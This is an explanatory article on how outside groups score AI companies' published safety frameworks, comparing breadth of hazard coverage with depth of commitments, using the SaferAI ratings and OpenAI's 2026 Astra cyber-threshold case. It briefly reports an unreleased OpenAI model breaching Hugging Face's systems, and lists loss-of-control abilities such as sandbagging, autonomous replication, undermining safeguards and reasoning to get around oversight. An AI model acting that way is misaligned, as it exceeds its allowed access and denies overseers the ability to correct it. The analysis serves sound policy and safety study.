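# Breadth versus depth in auditing corporate AI safety frameworks

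## Company safety frameworks and the ratings of them

A safety framework is a policy that an AI company publishes on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable AI models. These risks include help with making biological weapons, cyberattacks on well-defended systems, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework.

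Several outside groups now score companies' AI safety frameworks. Hazard categories (named types of danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks) are easy to count, but what a company has committed to do about each one is much harder to score. A rating that counts hazards could therefore place a framework that names many hazards but promises little about any of them above one that makes substantial, enforceable promises about two or three.

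### From a named hazard to a decision

OpenAI went through the whole process in public in August 2026, with a model called Astra. The hazard was cyberattack, one of three areas that OpenAI tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI had defined a capability threshold there called Critical, a level of model ability at which the framework requires a response. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown security flaws and build working exploits for them, without human help, across many well-protected real-world systems. It also does so if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, one level down, at High.

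In the first week of August, Astra did well enough on OpenAI's internal tests that the company could not rule out that it met the Critical threshold. OpenAI moved work on the model into isolated environments, cut back network and tool access, and strengthened the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Astra was only part of the reason for these pauses. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems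 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

The process goes from a hazard to a threshold, a test, a set of safeguards and a decision. OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and chose the safeguards itself, though it said it would work with government agencies and some AI safety organisations to test the model.

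*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller version of the same path, which draws on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The company first states its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, ideally as a severity of harm with a probability. It then pairs each capability threshold with a safeguard threshold, which sets how well the company's protections must work once a model crosses the capability threshold. If the protections fall short, the company pauses development or deployment until they are good enough. The pairing lets outsiders ask whether protections of that strength would bring the risk back under the stated tolerance.

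### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, writes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the concept of company safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one on September 19 of that year. OpenAI (2023) followed on December 18 with a framework it labelled a beta. Google DeepMind was third, publishing version 1.0 of its framework on May 17, 2024.

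At the AI Seoul Summit the same month, AI companies from several continents agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the signatories promised to publish a safety framework for evaluating and managing severe AI risks. Three companies had already done so unprompted. After the summit, a signatory that didn't publish a framework would be visibly breaking its promise, although the promise was still voluntary.

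Twelve signatories of the commitments had published a safety framework when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six other signatories had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

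Companies revise these documents, some of them often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a changelog of nine versions, five of them from 2026, and Anthropic still listed the July version as current in December. Google DeepMind lists four versions since 2024. OpenAI has had two in almost three years and announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the second.

| Company | Framework | First version | Latest version |
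|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 19, 2023 | 3.4, effective July 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 18, 2023 | 2, April 15, 2025 (rewrite announced) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 17, 2024 | 3.1, April 17, 2026 |

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in early 2025. xAI released a draft and then, in August 2025, a final version. The two companies' scores below are based on these documents, which either company may have revised since.

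Some companies have also written a second document with new laws in mind. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to explain how its practices line up with legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Anthropic had published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has entries for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is one of the three tracked categories in the Preparedness Framework, so a count of the hazards OpenAI covers depends on which document the rater uses.

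### Breadth and depth

Breadth here means how many hazard categories a company addresses in its framework. A coverage score measures breadth against a reference list, so a company that addresses four of the eight hazards on a list would score 50%. Depth means how specific, binding and checkable the company's commitments are for the hazards it covers.

The Astra case shows why breadth does not guarantee depth. If OpenAI had written only that it monitors cybersecurity risks and may take further measures as appropriate, its coverage score would be the same, because cybersecurity would still be on the list. But nobody could have pointed to a threshold that Astra had crossed, and OpenAI could have carried on as before without breaking its word. Discretionary wording such as "may" and "as appropriate" leaves the company free not to act.

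Breadth still has value. A company could write an excellent commitment on biological weapons, with a measured threshold and an outside auditor, and still have done nothing about Astra. A hazard missing from the framework has no threshold and probably no scheduled test. The worry about coverage scores is only that they give marks for mentioning a hazard, which a company can do in one sentence.

Raters also differ in what they judge. Some judge the text, meaning what the company has promised. Others judge conduct, meaning whether the company kept its promises, or results, meaning whether its safeguards kept the danger down. A good score on one of these is weak evidence about the others. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but, as Stelling and colleagues note, released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers normally report such results. A rater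 who reads only the framework would miss this failure of conduct. The Hugging Face breach was a failure of results. One of OpenAI's models got into another company's systems even though OpenAI had a framework with cybersecurity thresholds in force at the time. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

A rater who scores text will also underrate a company whose internal practice is careful but whose public document is thin. Without independent auditing, an outsider can't tell that company apart from one whose practice is as thin as its document.

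### The SaferAI study

Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, have scored the texts in the most detail. The March 2026 version of their study covers all twelve frameworks. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything the companies published, including model cards and research papers. For this study, the researchers used only the frameworks. They reasoned that a framework is a standing commitment, while a research paper may describe something a company did once. They also thought that counting every publication would favour large companies, which publish more, and that model cards vary too much in detail to score consistently.

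They scored each framework on 65 criteria, grouped into four dimensions:

- **Risk identification:** how the company classifies known hazards, looks for unknown ones, and models the way a hazard could turn into harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** whether it states a risk tolerance and turns it into capability thresholds and safeguard thresholds.
- **Risk treatment:** what protections it will use, whether it specifies them in advance, and how it checks that they work.
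- **Risk governance:** who decides, who oversees the decision, who audits it, and what the company tells the public.

Every criterion comes with a checklist. For risk tolerance, for instance, the researchers checked whether the company explicitly stated the most risk it would accept in each hazard category, which might be measured in economic damage for cyberattacks and in deaths for chemical and biological weapons.

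Each criterion is scored at one of seven levels from 0% to 100%. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the subject of the criterion, 10% if it only acknowledges it, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 50% for a structured approach that still has important gaps. The higher levels are 75%, 90% and 100%, with 100% reserved for the highest possible standard. Discretionary wording lowers the score, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". On some criteria, a company can recover the lost points through third-party auditing, because an auditor can check actual practice even where the public commitment is weakly worded.

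One researcher first scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. The study rates twelve companies on 65 criteria, which makes 780 separate judgements. For each one it gives a score, quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can see exactly which judgements they disagree with.

Criteria carry different weights within a dimension, but the total is the plain average of the four dimensions. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, in the order listed above, which averages to 34%. The equal weighting limits how much breadth can add to the total. Direct credit for naming hazards falls under risk identification, which makes up a quarter of the total and also covers the search for unknown hazards and risk modelling. The SaferAI total therefore mostly measures depth, at least as far as depth shows in a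 text.

The totals are low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). Small gaps in this ranking probably mean very little. The researchers concede that reasonable people could disagree over whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, and a few such disagreements could easily swap Anthropic with OpenAI, or Meta with Google DeepMind.

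The 18% score isn't comparable to an exam mark, because Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and built its criteria from the practice of industries that have managed deadly risks for decades. A more telling comparison is the "peer ceiling" of 51%, which they calculated by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion and adding these up with the usual weights. A company could reach it by matching, on each criterion, what at least one competitor has already put in writing.

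How much companies could improve by copying their peers varies widely by area. In risk governance, the peer ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%, so good provisions exist that most companies have not adopted. In risk analysis and evaluation, the ceiling is only 28%, which OpenAI already scores. OpenAI therefore has almost nothing to learn from its peers about tolerances and thresholds, and better text would have to come from elsewhere.

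Stelling and colleagues scored whether a company describes a process, but even a careful reading of the text could not show whether the process is any good. A company could earn marks for clearly defining its capability thresholds, even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It could also earn marks for promising an outside audit, even if it then hired an auditor who lacked the expertise.

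The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third, ahead of those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. This is a reason for caution about G42's rank, and perhaps about any part of the peer ceiling that relies on G42's text. It hardly affects the overall results, since the median is 18% with or without G42.

The ratings are also partly out of date, because the researchers judged texts from 2025 or earlier and several companies have since replaced theirs. The study rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and has revised version 3.0 four times since. Google DeepMind also published its current version after the study. OpenAI's 33% still applies to the latest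 published version of its Preparedness Framework, which the company has said it is rewriting.

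## Counting the hazard categories a framework covers

To calculate a coverage score, a rater chooses a reference list of hazards, decides what counts as one category, searches the framework for each category, decides how much credit to give each passage, and divides the total credit by the length of the list. Every step except the division requires judgement, and different choices can give the same OpenAI framework a score anywhere from 13% to 91%.

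In a yes/no count, a category earns 1 if the company addresses it in its framework and 0 if it does not. For a list of n categories with credits x₁ to xₙ, the coverage score C is:

C = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

A graded count uses the same formula but allows credits between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for a category the company mentions without elaborating. A rater who thinks some categories matter more than others can multiply each credit by a weight and divide the total by the sum of the weights. Without weights, all categories count equally, so each is worth 25 percentage points on a list of four and about four points on a list of 24.

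### Reference lists

Stelling and colleagues looked for four main hazards, which is about as few as a useful list can have: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; manipulation; and automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has chapters on eight kinds of risk: criminal uses of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on the labour market, and risks to human autonomy. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. If a company's framework ignored those four subjects, the same framework would probably score better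 against the 2026 edition than against the 2025 one.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is much longer. It sorts more than 1,600 risks from academic papers and research reports into seven domains and 24 subdomains, which range from unfair discrimination to environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) uses the 24 subdomains to check which risks OpenAI had prioritised.

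*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) has the longest list, with 314 risk categories. The researchers extracted them by going line by line through eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 company policies from nine AI developers. They arranged the categories in a hierarchy with 4 at the top level, 16 at the second, 45 at the third and all 314 at the bottom. A rater who adopts this taxonomy therefore still has to choose which level to use.

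The researchers also published their own graded coverage score at the 45-category level. A category earns 0.5 if a company mentions it without elaboration. They scored usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model, but not safety frameworks. DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI all scored above 70%. DeepSeek scored highest, but it was one of the developers with no safety framework when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment.

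*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* warns that its coverage figures do not measure how much effort a company puts into reducing risks. Of the nine companies, only DeepSeek offered services in all three jurisdictions, so its policies had more rules to address. Some of the extra categories, such as "subverting state power", came from Chinese regulators' demands. The researchers regard these as censorship, so a higher score for covering them should hardly count in a company's favour.

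Building a list out of company policies and then scoring the same policies against it is also somewhat circular. Google's usage policy for its Gemma models mentions accounting and government services among the fields where a model should not give unlicensed advice or make misleading claims of expertise. No other developer mentioned either field, so both became new entries at the bottom level of the list, where Google would automatically get credit and the other developers would not.

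### One framework, many scores

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good test case because it divides hazards by priority. OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, its name for automated AI research. It also lists hazards for research, including nuclear and radiological weapons and four abilities that could contribute to loss of control: working autonomously over long periods, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), autonomous replication, and undermining safeguards.

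Even careful readers have described that second group differently. Stelling and colleagues call the four loss-of-control abilities "tracked subcategories". Coggins and colleagues classify OpenAI's plans for AI that goes "rogue" as research without systematic evaluation, along with nuclear and radiological weapons. A rater has to decide whether such research earns full credit, half credit or none.

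The table shows how each decision affects OpenAI's score. On the short list, which has four hazards, CBRN gets full credit because OpenAI tracks two of the four weapon types, and manipulation gets no credit.

| Reference list | Entries | Credit for tracked hazards only | Half credit for research | Full credit for any mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 4 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Short list with CBRN split into four | 7 | 57% | 71% | 86% |
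| Short list plus four loss-of-control subtypes | 8 | 38% | 63% | 88% |
| Short list with both changes | 11 | 36% | 64% | 91% |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 24 | 13% | 19% | 25% |

Splitting a category can raise or lower a company's score. Suppose a company has full credit for a category, and the rater divides it into m parts, of which the company covers c. The score rises only if (c − 1)/(m − 1) is greater than the old score, meaning that the company covers a larger share of the added entries than it covered of the original list. Splitting CBRN adds three entries. If only tracked hazards count, OpenAI covers one of the three added entries, and its score falls from 75% to 57%. If any mention counts, it covers all three, and its score rises to 86%.

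Splitting a category also changes the weights, whether or not the rater intends it. CBRN makes up a quarter of the short list but four sevenths of the list that names each weapon type separately. A rater who believes that nuclear and biological weapons need quite different safeguards has a good reason to separate them, but doing so also implies the much bigger claim that weapons of mass destruction matter more than cyberattacks, manipulation and automated research combined.

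The low scores in the bottom row are easy to misread. The first column's score rests on Coggins and colleagues' finding that OpenAI prioritised 3 of the 24 subdomains for evaluation, which they read as a serious gap. Many of the other 21, such as unequal performance across groups, were never meant to be covered by a policy on severe risks, and OpenAI handles some of them elsewhere. For instance, it tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias and hallucinations, neither of which is a tracked category. So 13% is a fair measure of how much of the MIT list the framework covers, but it doesn't show well how much OpenAI does about AI risks in general.

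The MIT list's categories also fit safety frameworks poorly. Cyberattacks and weapons development share one subdomain, but AI self-improvement earns OpenAI credit in two, because Coggins and colleagues matched it to both dangerous capabilities and governance failure (oversight that cannot keep up with AI development). OpenAI could therefore delete its cybersecurity category, including the threshold that its Astra model crossed in 2026, and still score 3 out of 24, while deleting self-improvement instead would lower its score to 1.

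The eight-chapter list creates a different matching problem because it has no chapter on automated AI research. OpenAI's tracked categories score 25% if the rater gives self-improvement no credit, and 38% if the rater files it under loss of control. Either choice is defensible, because OpenAI's description of self-improvement mentions the risk of losing human control over the AI system.

### The hazards in three companies' frameworks

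Someone has to read each framework to fill in a checklist accurately, because keyword searching, though the quickest method, misses some relevant passages and returns some irrelevant ones. OpenAI writes "AI self-improvement" where Anthropic writes "automated R&D", so a search for either phrase would miss the other company. A search for "manipulation" in Anthropic's current framework finds passages about AI systems that tamper with evidence or deceive the people overseeing them, not about the use of AI to manipulate the public, which is what raters usually mean by the category.

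The table gives the result for the three companies that published the first frameworks. The Google DeepMind column describes the older version that Stelling and colleagues rated.

| Hazard | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version rated by SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, with two thresholds | Tracked | Yes, as part of CBRN |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Research only | Yes, as part of CBRN |
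| Cyberattacks | No | Tracked | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Tracked | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes, as misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Research only | Yes, including instrumental reasoning |

If covering any of the four weapon types earns credit for CBRN, Google DeepMind scores 100% on the short list, OpenAI 75% and Anthropic 50%. This happens to reverse their order in SaferAI's totals, although those totals include an older Anthropic framework. Adding loss of control as a fifth entry would raise Anthropic to 60%. It would also lower OpenAI to 60% if only tracked hazards count.

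A rater must decide early whether a category is a threshold or a hazard. Anthropic's table of thresholds has four rows but covers three hazards, because two of the rows concern biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the first of these two thresholds if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of a known kind. It reaches the second if it lets a well-funded team develop new weapons without recruiting one of the few specialists in the world who could otherwise do it.

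Anthropic's zero for cyberattacks is also misleading in one respect, because the company has protections against one form of cyber misuse outside its safety framework. Anthropic writes in the framework that the document is not meant to be comprehensive and that it deals with other concerns through its usage policy. In *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, the company announced that it was expanding its cyber safeguards to prevent people from finding new ways to break widely used encryption. A rater who reads only the framework still has to score the category zero. Whether a hazard belongs in the framework is a separate question, and it matters for enforcement.

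### SaferAI's criterion for known risks

The nearest thing to a coverage score in the SaferAI study is criterion 1.1.1, which concerns how well a company covers the risks in the literature. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve companies these scores:

| Score on criterion 1.1.1 | Companies |
|---|---|
| 75% | Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| 50% | Anthropic, Magic, xAI |
| 25% | Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA |
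| 10% | Cohere |

Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four main hazards, so a plain count would give it 100%. It scored 75% because the researchers' checklist also includes other items. OpenAI, which left out manipulation, got the same score. One item is whether a company tried to break loss of control down into more specific dangers, which OpenAI did in more detail than anyone else. Google DeepMind separated out instrumental reasoning, in which a model works out steps that would help it reach a goal, possibly including steps to get around human oversight. Companies could also earn credit by citing a risk taxonomy or otherwise explaining how they chose their hazards.

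A company that omits one of the four hazard categories can make up for it by justifying the omission well, which the researchers score under a separate criterion. In their written commentary, they give OpenAI 63% and Google DeepMind 43% for the classification of known risks. These figures are averages of the two criteria, so they don't measure coverage alone.

Criterion 1.1.1 therefore partly measures how carefully a company thought about its list, which makes it more informative than a count but harder to reproduce. Anyone can check whether Google DeepMind names harmful manipulation, but it is much less obvious that naming all four hazards and breaking down one a little should earn the same score as naming three and breaking down one thoroughly.

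The criterion accounts for only 5% of SaferAI's total score. It makes up half of the score for classifying known risks, which is 40% of the risk identification dimension. A company that went from 25% to 75% on the criterion would gain 2.5 percentage points overall.

### An early checklist of practices

Raters had used a similar method before most companies had frameworks to score. On October 27, 2023, shortly before the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government published 42 recommended practices for developers of the most capable AI, and six companies released their safety policies the same day. Fifteen researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, then compared the policies with the recommended practices in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge published on its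 website.

The researchers gave each company 2 points for a practice it met, 1 for one it might have met and 0 for one it failed to meet, then divided the total by the maximum of 84. Anthropic came first with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft (75% each), OpenAI (74%), Amazon (58%) and Meta (48%). At least two people checked every score, and the group put its spreadsheet online so readers could substitute their own scores.

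This uses the same graded formula, with credits of 0, 0.5 and 1, but the entries are practices such as securing model weights, auditing training data and reporting to governments, so a company could score well without naming a single hazard. A half mark here means that the raters were unsure, whereas in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* it means that a company mentioned something only briefly.

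The exercise showed how much a checklist's results depend on the wording of its items. All six companies met the recommendation to conduct research to advance AI safety, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suggest the government may have phrased too vaguely. An item that every company satisfies raises all the scores without distinguishing between companies. None of the six met the more specific recommendation to prepare for worst-case misuse, for example by making sure they could quickly withdraw a model. Most of the points Anthropic lost were for data controls, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about user data, when the question covered training data in general.

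Hazard lists have the same weakness to a greater degree, because an entry like "cyberattacks" is only a topic, while "Conduct research to advance AI safety" at least describes something a company does.

### What a count is worth

Counting hazard categories takes little work. Checking twelve frameworks against the short list requires 48 yes/no decisions, whereas Stelling and colleagues wrote more than 100,000 words to explain their 780 scores and suggest improvements. A count is also easy to repeat, since two people with the same list and the same rules for credit should get nearly the same answer. A company wrongly given a zero for a hazard can settle the matter by pointing to the passage that addresses it.

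Counting categories also helps raters catch deletions. Coggins and colleagues note that OpenAI rated its o1 model "Medium" for persuasion capabilities before releasing it in 2024. Persuasion is not one of the three categories that OpenAI now tracks. A rater who applied the same list to each new version would notice the change without having to judge whether it was justified.

A yes/no count of hazard categories can give a mention the same credit as a working control. Anthropic, for example, names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as fields in which fully automated research could threaten international security. It says its evaluations will focus for now on AI research, which is easier to test. If a checklist had a separate entry for each field, Anthropic would get the same credit for all four, even though it is not yet testing three of them.

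A company can get credit for a clause that lets it loosen its safeguards. Coggins and colleagues recorded partial coverage of "competitive dynamics", the danger that companies cut corners in a race with each other, because of a clause in OpenAI's framework. Under certain conditions, the clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. The clause does address the hazard, and in it OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the competitor. But Coggins and colleagues point out that in practice it makes OpenAI more tolerant of deploying dangerous capabilities.

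Half credit for bare mentions reduces the problem without removing it. On a long list, a company that wants a higher rating can still gain much more by briefly mentioning many hazards than by addressing one thoroughly. With half credit for research, OpenAI scores 19% on the 24 MIT subdomains. Adding one sentence about each of the 18 it currently ignores would raise its score to 56%, while building a full programme of thresholds, tests and safeguards for one of those 18 would raise it to only 23%.

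Raters could close the loophole by giving almost no credit for mentioning a hazard and reserving most of it for hazards with a defined threshold, a scheduled test and a safeguard that someone has checked. But counting would then lose most of its appeal, because raters would have to judge whether each threshold is clear and each safeguard adequate, and companies could reasonably dispute those judgments.

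## Hazards that frameworks leave out

Breadth matters most when a company leaves out a hazard that turns out to be real. Because OpenAI had set a Critical threshold for cyberattacks, it could warn the public within a day of concluding that Astra might have crossed it. If tests had shown that Astra was very good at manipulating voters, OpenAI would have had no threshold to report against, and outsiders could not have checked whether it had kept its commitments.

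Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, add that gaps are especially dangerous when something is searching for them. Against a system very good at exploiting edge cases, they argue, covering 99% of possible attacks can mean defending successfully only 1% of the time. This seems right for attacks within one hazard category, such as the many ways into a computer network, but it is less convincing across categories, since a thief who can't get help with a cyberattack is unlikely to turn to nuclear weapons. An AI system working against its operators, however, might well use any route they had left unguarded.

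A company can omit a hazard that experts already worry about, omit one without giving a reason, or have no process for finding hazards that nobody has listed yet. Collman and colleagues compare dealing with hazards to crossing a minefield, where people need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and allow for the ones they still can't detect. A coverage score measures only how many of the known hazards a company has identified.

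### SaferAI's results on omissions

Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four hazards, and that most don't explain why they chose those. To score well for justifying its exclusions, a company must give strong grounds for omitting each main hazard it leaves out. These can be scientific literature, the company's own threat modelling if it is transparent, or the views of named outside experts. It earns further credit by listing hazards it might add later and saying what would lead it to add them.

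The table shows these scores next to two others that concern new hazards.

| Company | Justifying exclusions | Finding unknown risks before release | Finding and adding new risks after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 25% | 7% | 25% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 0% | 10% | 5% |
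| xAI | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 25% |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for justifying exclusions. Google DeepMind's score of 10% is puzzling, because under the checklist a company can also satisfy this criterion by covering all the main hazards and breaking down loss of control, and Google DeepMind did at least some of both. Perhaps the researchers thought its breakdown was too slight.

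Under SaferAI's coverage criterion, a company's reasons for leaving out a hazard can make up for the omission only if they score more than 50%. OpenAI comes closest but falls just short, so none of the twelve companies has made up for a missing hazard this way.

The results on unknown risks are worse, with no company scoring above 10%. For a high score, a company has to commit to open-ended pre-release red teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a fixed list. It also has to explain why the testers have enough time, access and expertise. Amazon and G42 indicate that red teaming may turn up new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". Stelling and colleagues write that eight companies scored 0% and the rest 10%, although their detailed scores show nine at 0%.

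These zeros may understate what the companies do. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper but got no credit for it because the researchers scored only the frameworks. The zeros do show that no company has clearly promised to keep looking for hazards its framework leaves out.

Meta scored far higher than the other companies on handling new risks after release. It commits to looking for them and to adding what it finds to its risk models, and it scored 75% on each part. Cohere came second on looking for new risks, with 50%, but scored 0% on having a way to act on what it finds. Meta's process is worth copying, though finding a hazard after release may be too late if the harm is irreversible. The process adds less than one percentage point to Meta's rating because the criterion makes up only 1.25% of SaferAI's total.

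### Cohere's case for leaving hazards out

Cohere sells AI models to businesses. In its framework, Cohere (2025) explains why it takes a different approach from developers that set thresholds for catastrophic risks such as radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication.

Cohere mainly argues that the research on these dangers is too weak, because studies often lack clear threat models or developed empirical methods. It makes the same complaint about research on biological weapons, saying that researchers look at access to information but neglect the other steps an attacker would need, and don't systematically compare AI models with tools like the internet. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

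Cohere also bases its risk ratings on who its customers are. It rates discrimination in summaries of job applicants' résumés as high in both likelihood and severity. It considers malware severe but unlikely, because businesses typically control what their staff can do with company systems.

The argument about customers is the better of the two. A model that summarises résumés on a company's own servers has no obvious use in building a nuclear weapon, and a developer with such customers can reasonably worry more about discrimination. But Cohere relies on controls that other companies run. In its fully private deployments, it has no access to the customer's data or computing environment, so it cannot see whether those controls are working.

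A bigger problem with the argument about research is that it treats weak evidence of danger as evidence of safety. According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies were also uncertain, but they drew the opposite conclusion from Cohere. This does not show that Cohere's models were dangerous, but Cohere could have made a much stronger case by publishing tests showing that its models were too weak to help with such weapons, and by saying what result would change its mind.

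Cohere considers a model acceptable for release if tests show no significant regressions from the previous version. This rule doesn't cover dangers that Cohere doesn't test for, however much they grow from one version to the next.

Anthropic once gave a similar reason for leaving out persuasion. In the March 2025 version of its framework, it recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but said it did not yet understand the capability well enough to include it. Collman and colleagues reply that a well-supported claim that the risk of catastrophe is below some percentage would justify an exclusion, but a lack of understanding does not. They believe building superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, so many readers will disagree with them about how much risk is acceptable, but their point about exclusions holds either way.

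It is hard to act on, though, because nobody can reliably estimate the risk from AI persuasion. Collman and colleagues would accept a guess, provided the company publishes it and updates it as it learns more. This would at least let outsiders see how much risk the company thinks it is leaving out.

Cohere had reason to revisit the question in July, when it announced that it would sign the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. But it still pointed to the February framework as the statement of its approach (Cohere, 2025).

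### OpenAI's inclusion test

OpenAI has a more systematic way to decide what to leave out. Since April 2025 it has tracked a capability only if the resulting risk meets all five of these criteria, which it says Meta's framework partly inspired:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
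- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it.

In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. In 2025 it dropped persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its list of hazards for research. It also split model autonomy into several parts. It tracked self-improvement but left long-range autonomy and autonomous replication for research, because their threat models were not yet mature enough.

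OpenAI says it demoted nuclear weapons because building one takes fissile material, specialised equipment and classified expertise, and because nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. The physical barriers are a good reason to think the risk is smaller than it first appears, but the need for a classified setting is only a reason to think it is hard to test.

Neither reason covers every nuclear danger. The *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, a project of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also considers attacks on facilities that process nuclear or radiological materials. An attacker would not need to design a weapon for these. The project aims to develop shared threat models and tests, so at least part of the industry thinks useful work is possible.

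Measurability is the weakest of the five criteria because a hazard can fail it simply for lack of a good test, whereas the other four concern how likely, how bad or how new a harm is. OpenAI promises to work on threat models and tests for hazards that fail it, and for some of them it also says what it would do in the meantime. If a model might be sandbagging, for instance, OpenAI would either find a testing method that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities. But for autonomous replication, the only response it lists is to make the hazard a tracked category, so it would have to set thresholds and safeguards when the danger was already close.

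OpenAI explains the removal of persuasion less well. It points out that it bans the use of its products to manipulate political views, investigates influence operations, and thinks many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It then says that persuasion does not fit its criteria, without saying which one it fails. Stelling and colleagues criticise both OpenAI and Meta for stating criteria without showing how the excluded hazards fall short of them. Persuasion most likely fails on severity. Whether it fails on newness is less clear, because although propaganda is old, cheap and personalised manipulation of a whole electorate would be new in both scale and cost.

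The day after the change, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had left persuasion out because it was thinking of harms that are mundane and reversible. He doesn't expect the harms to stay that way as models improve. If he is right, persuasion could come to meet OpenAI's own criteria, and a company that had stopped testing for it might be slow to notice.

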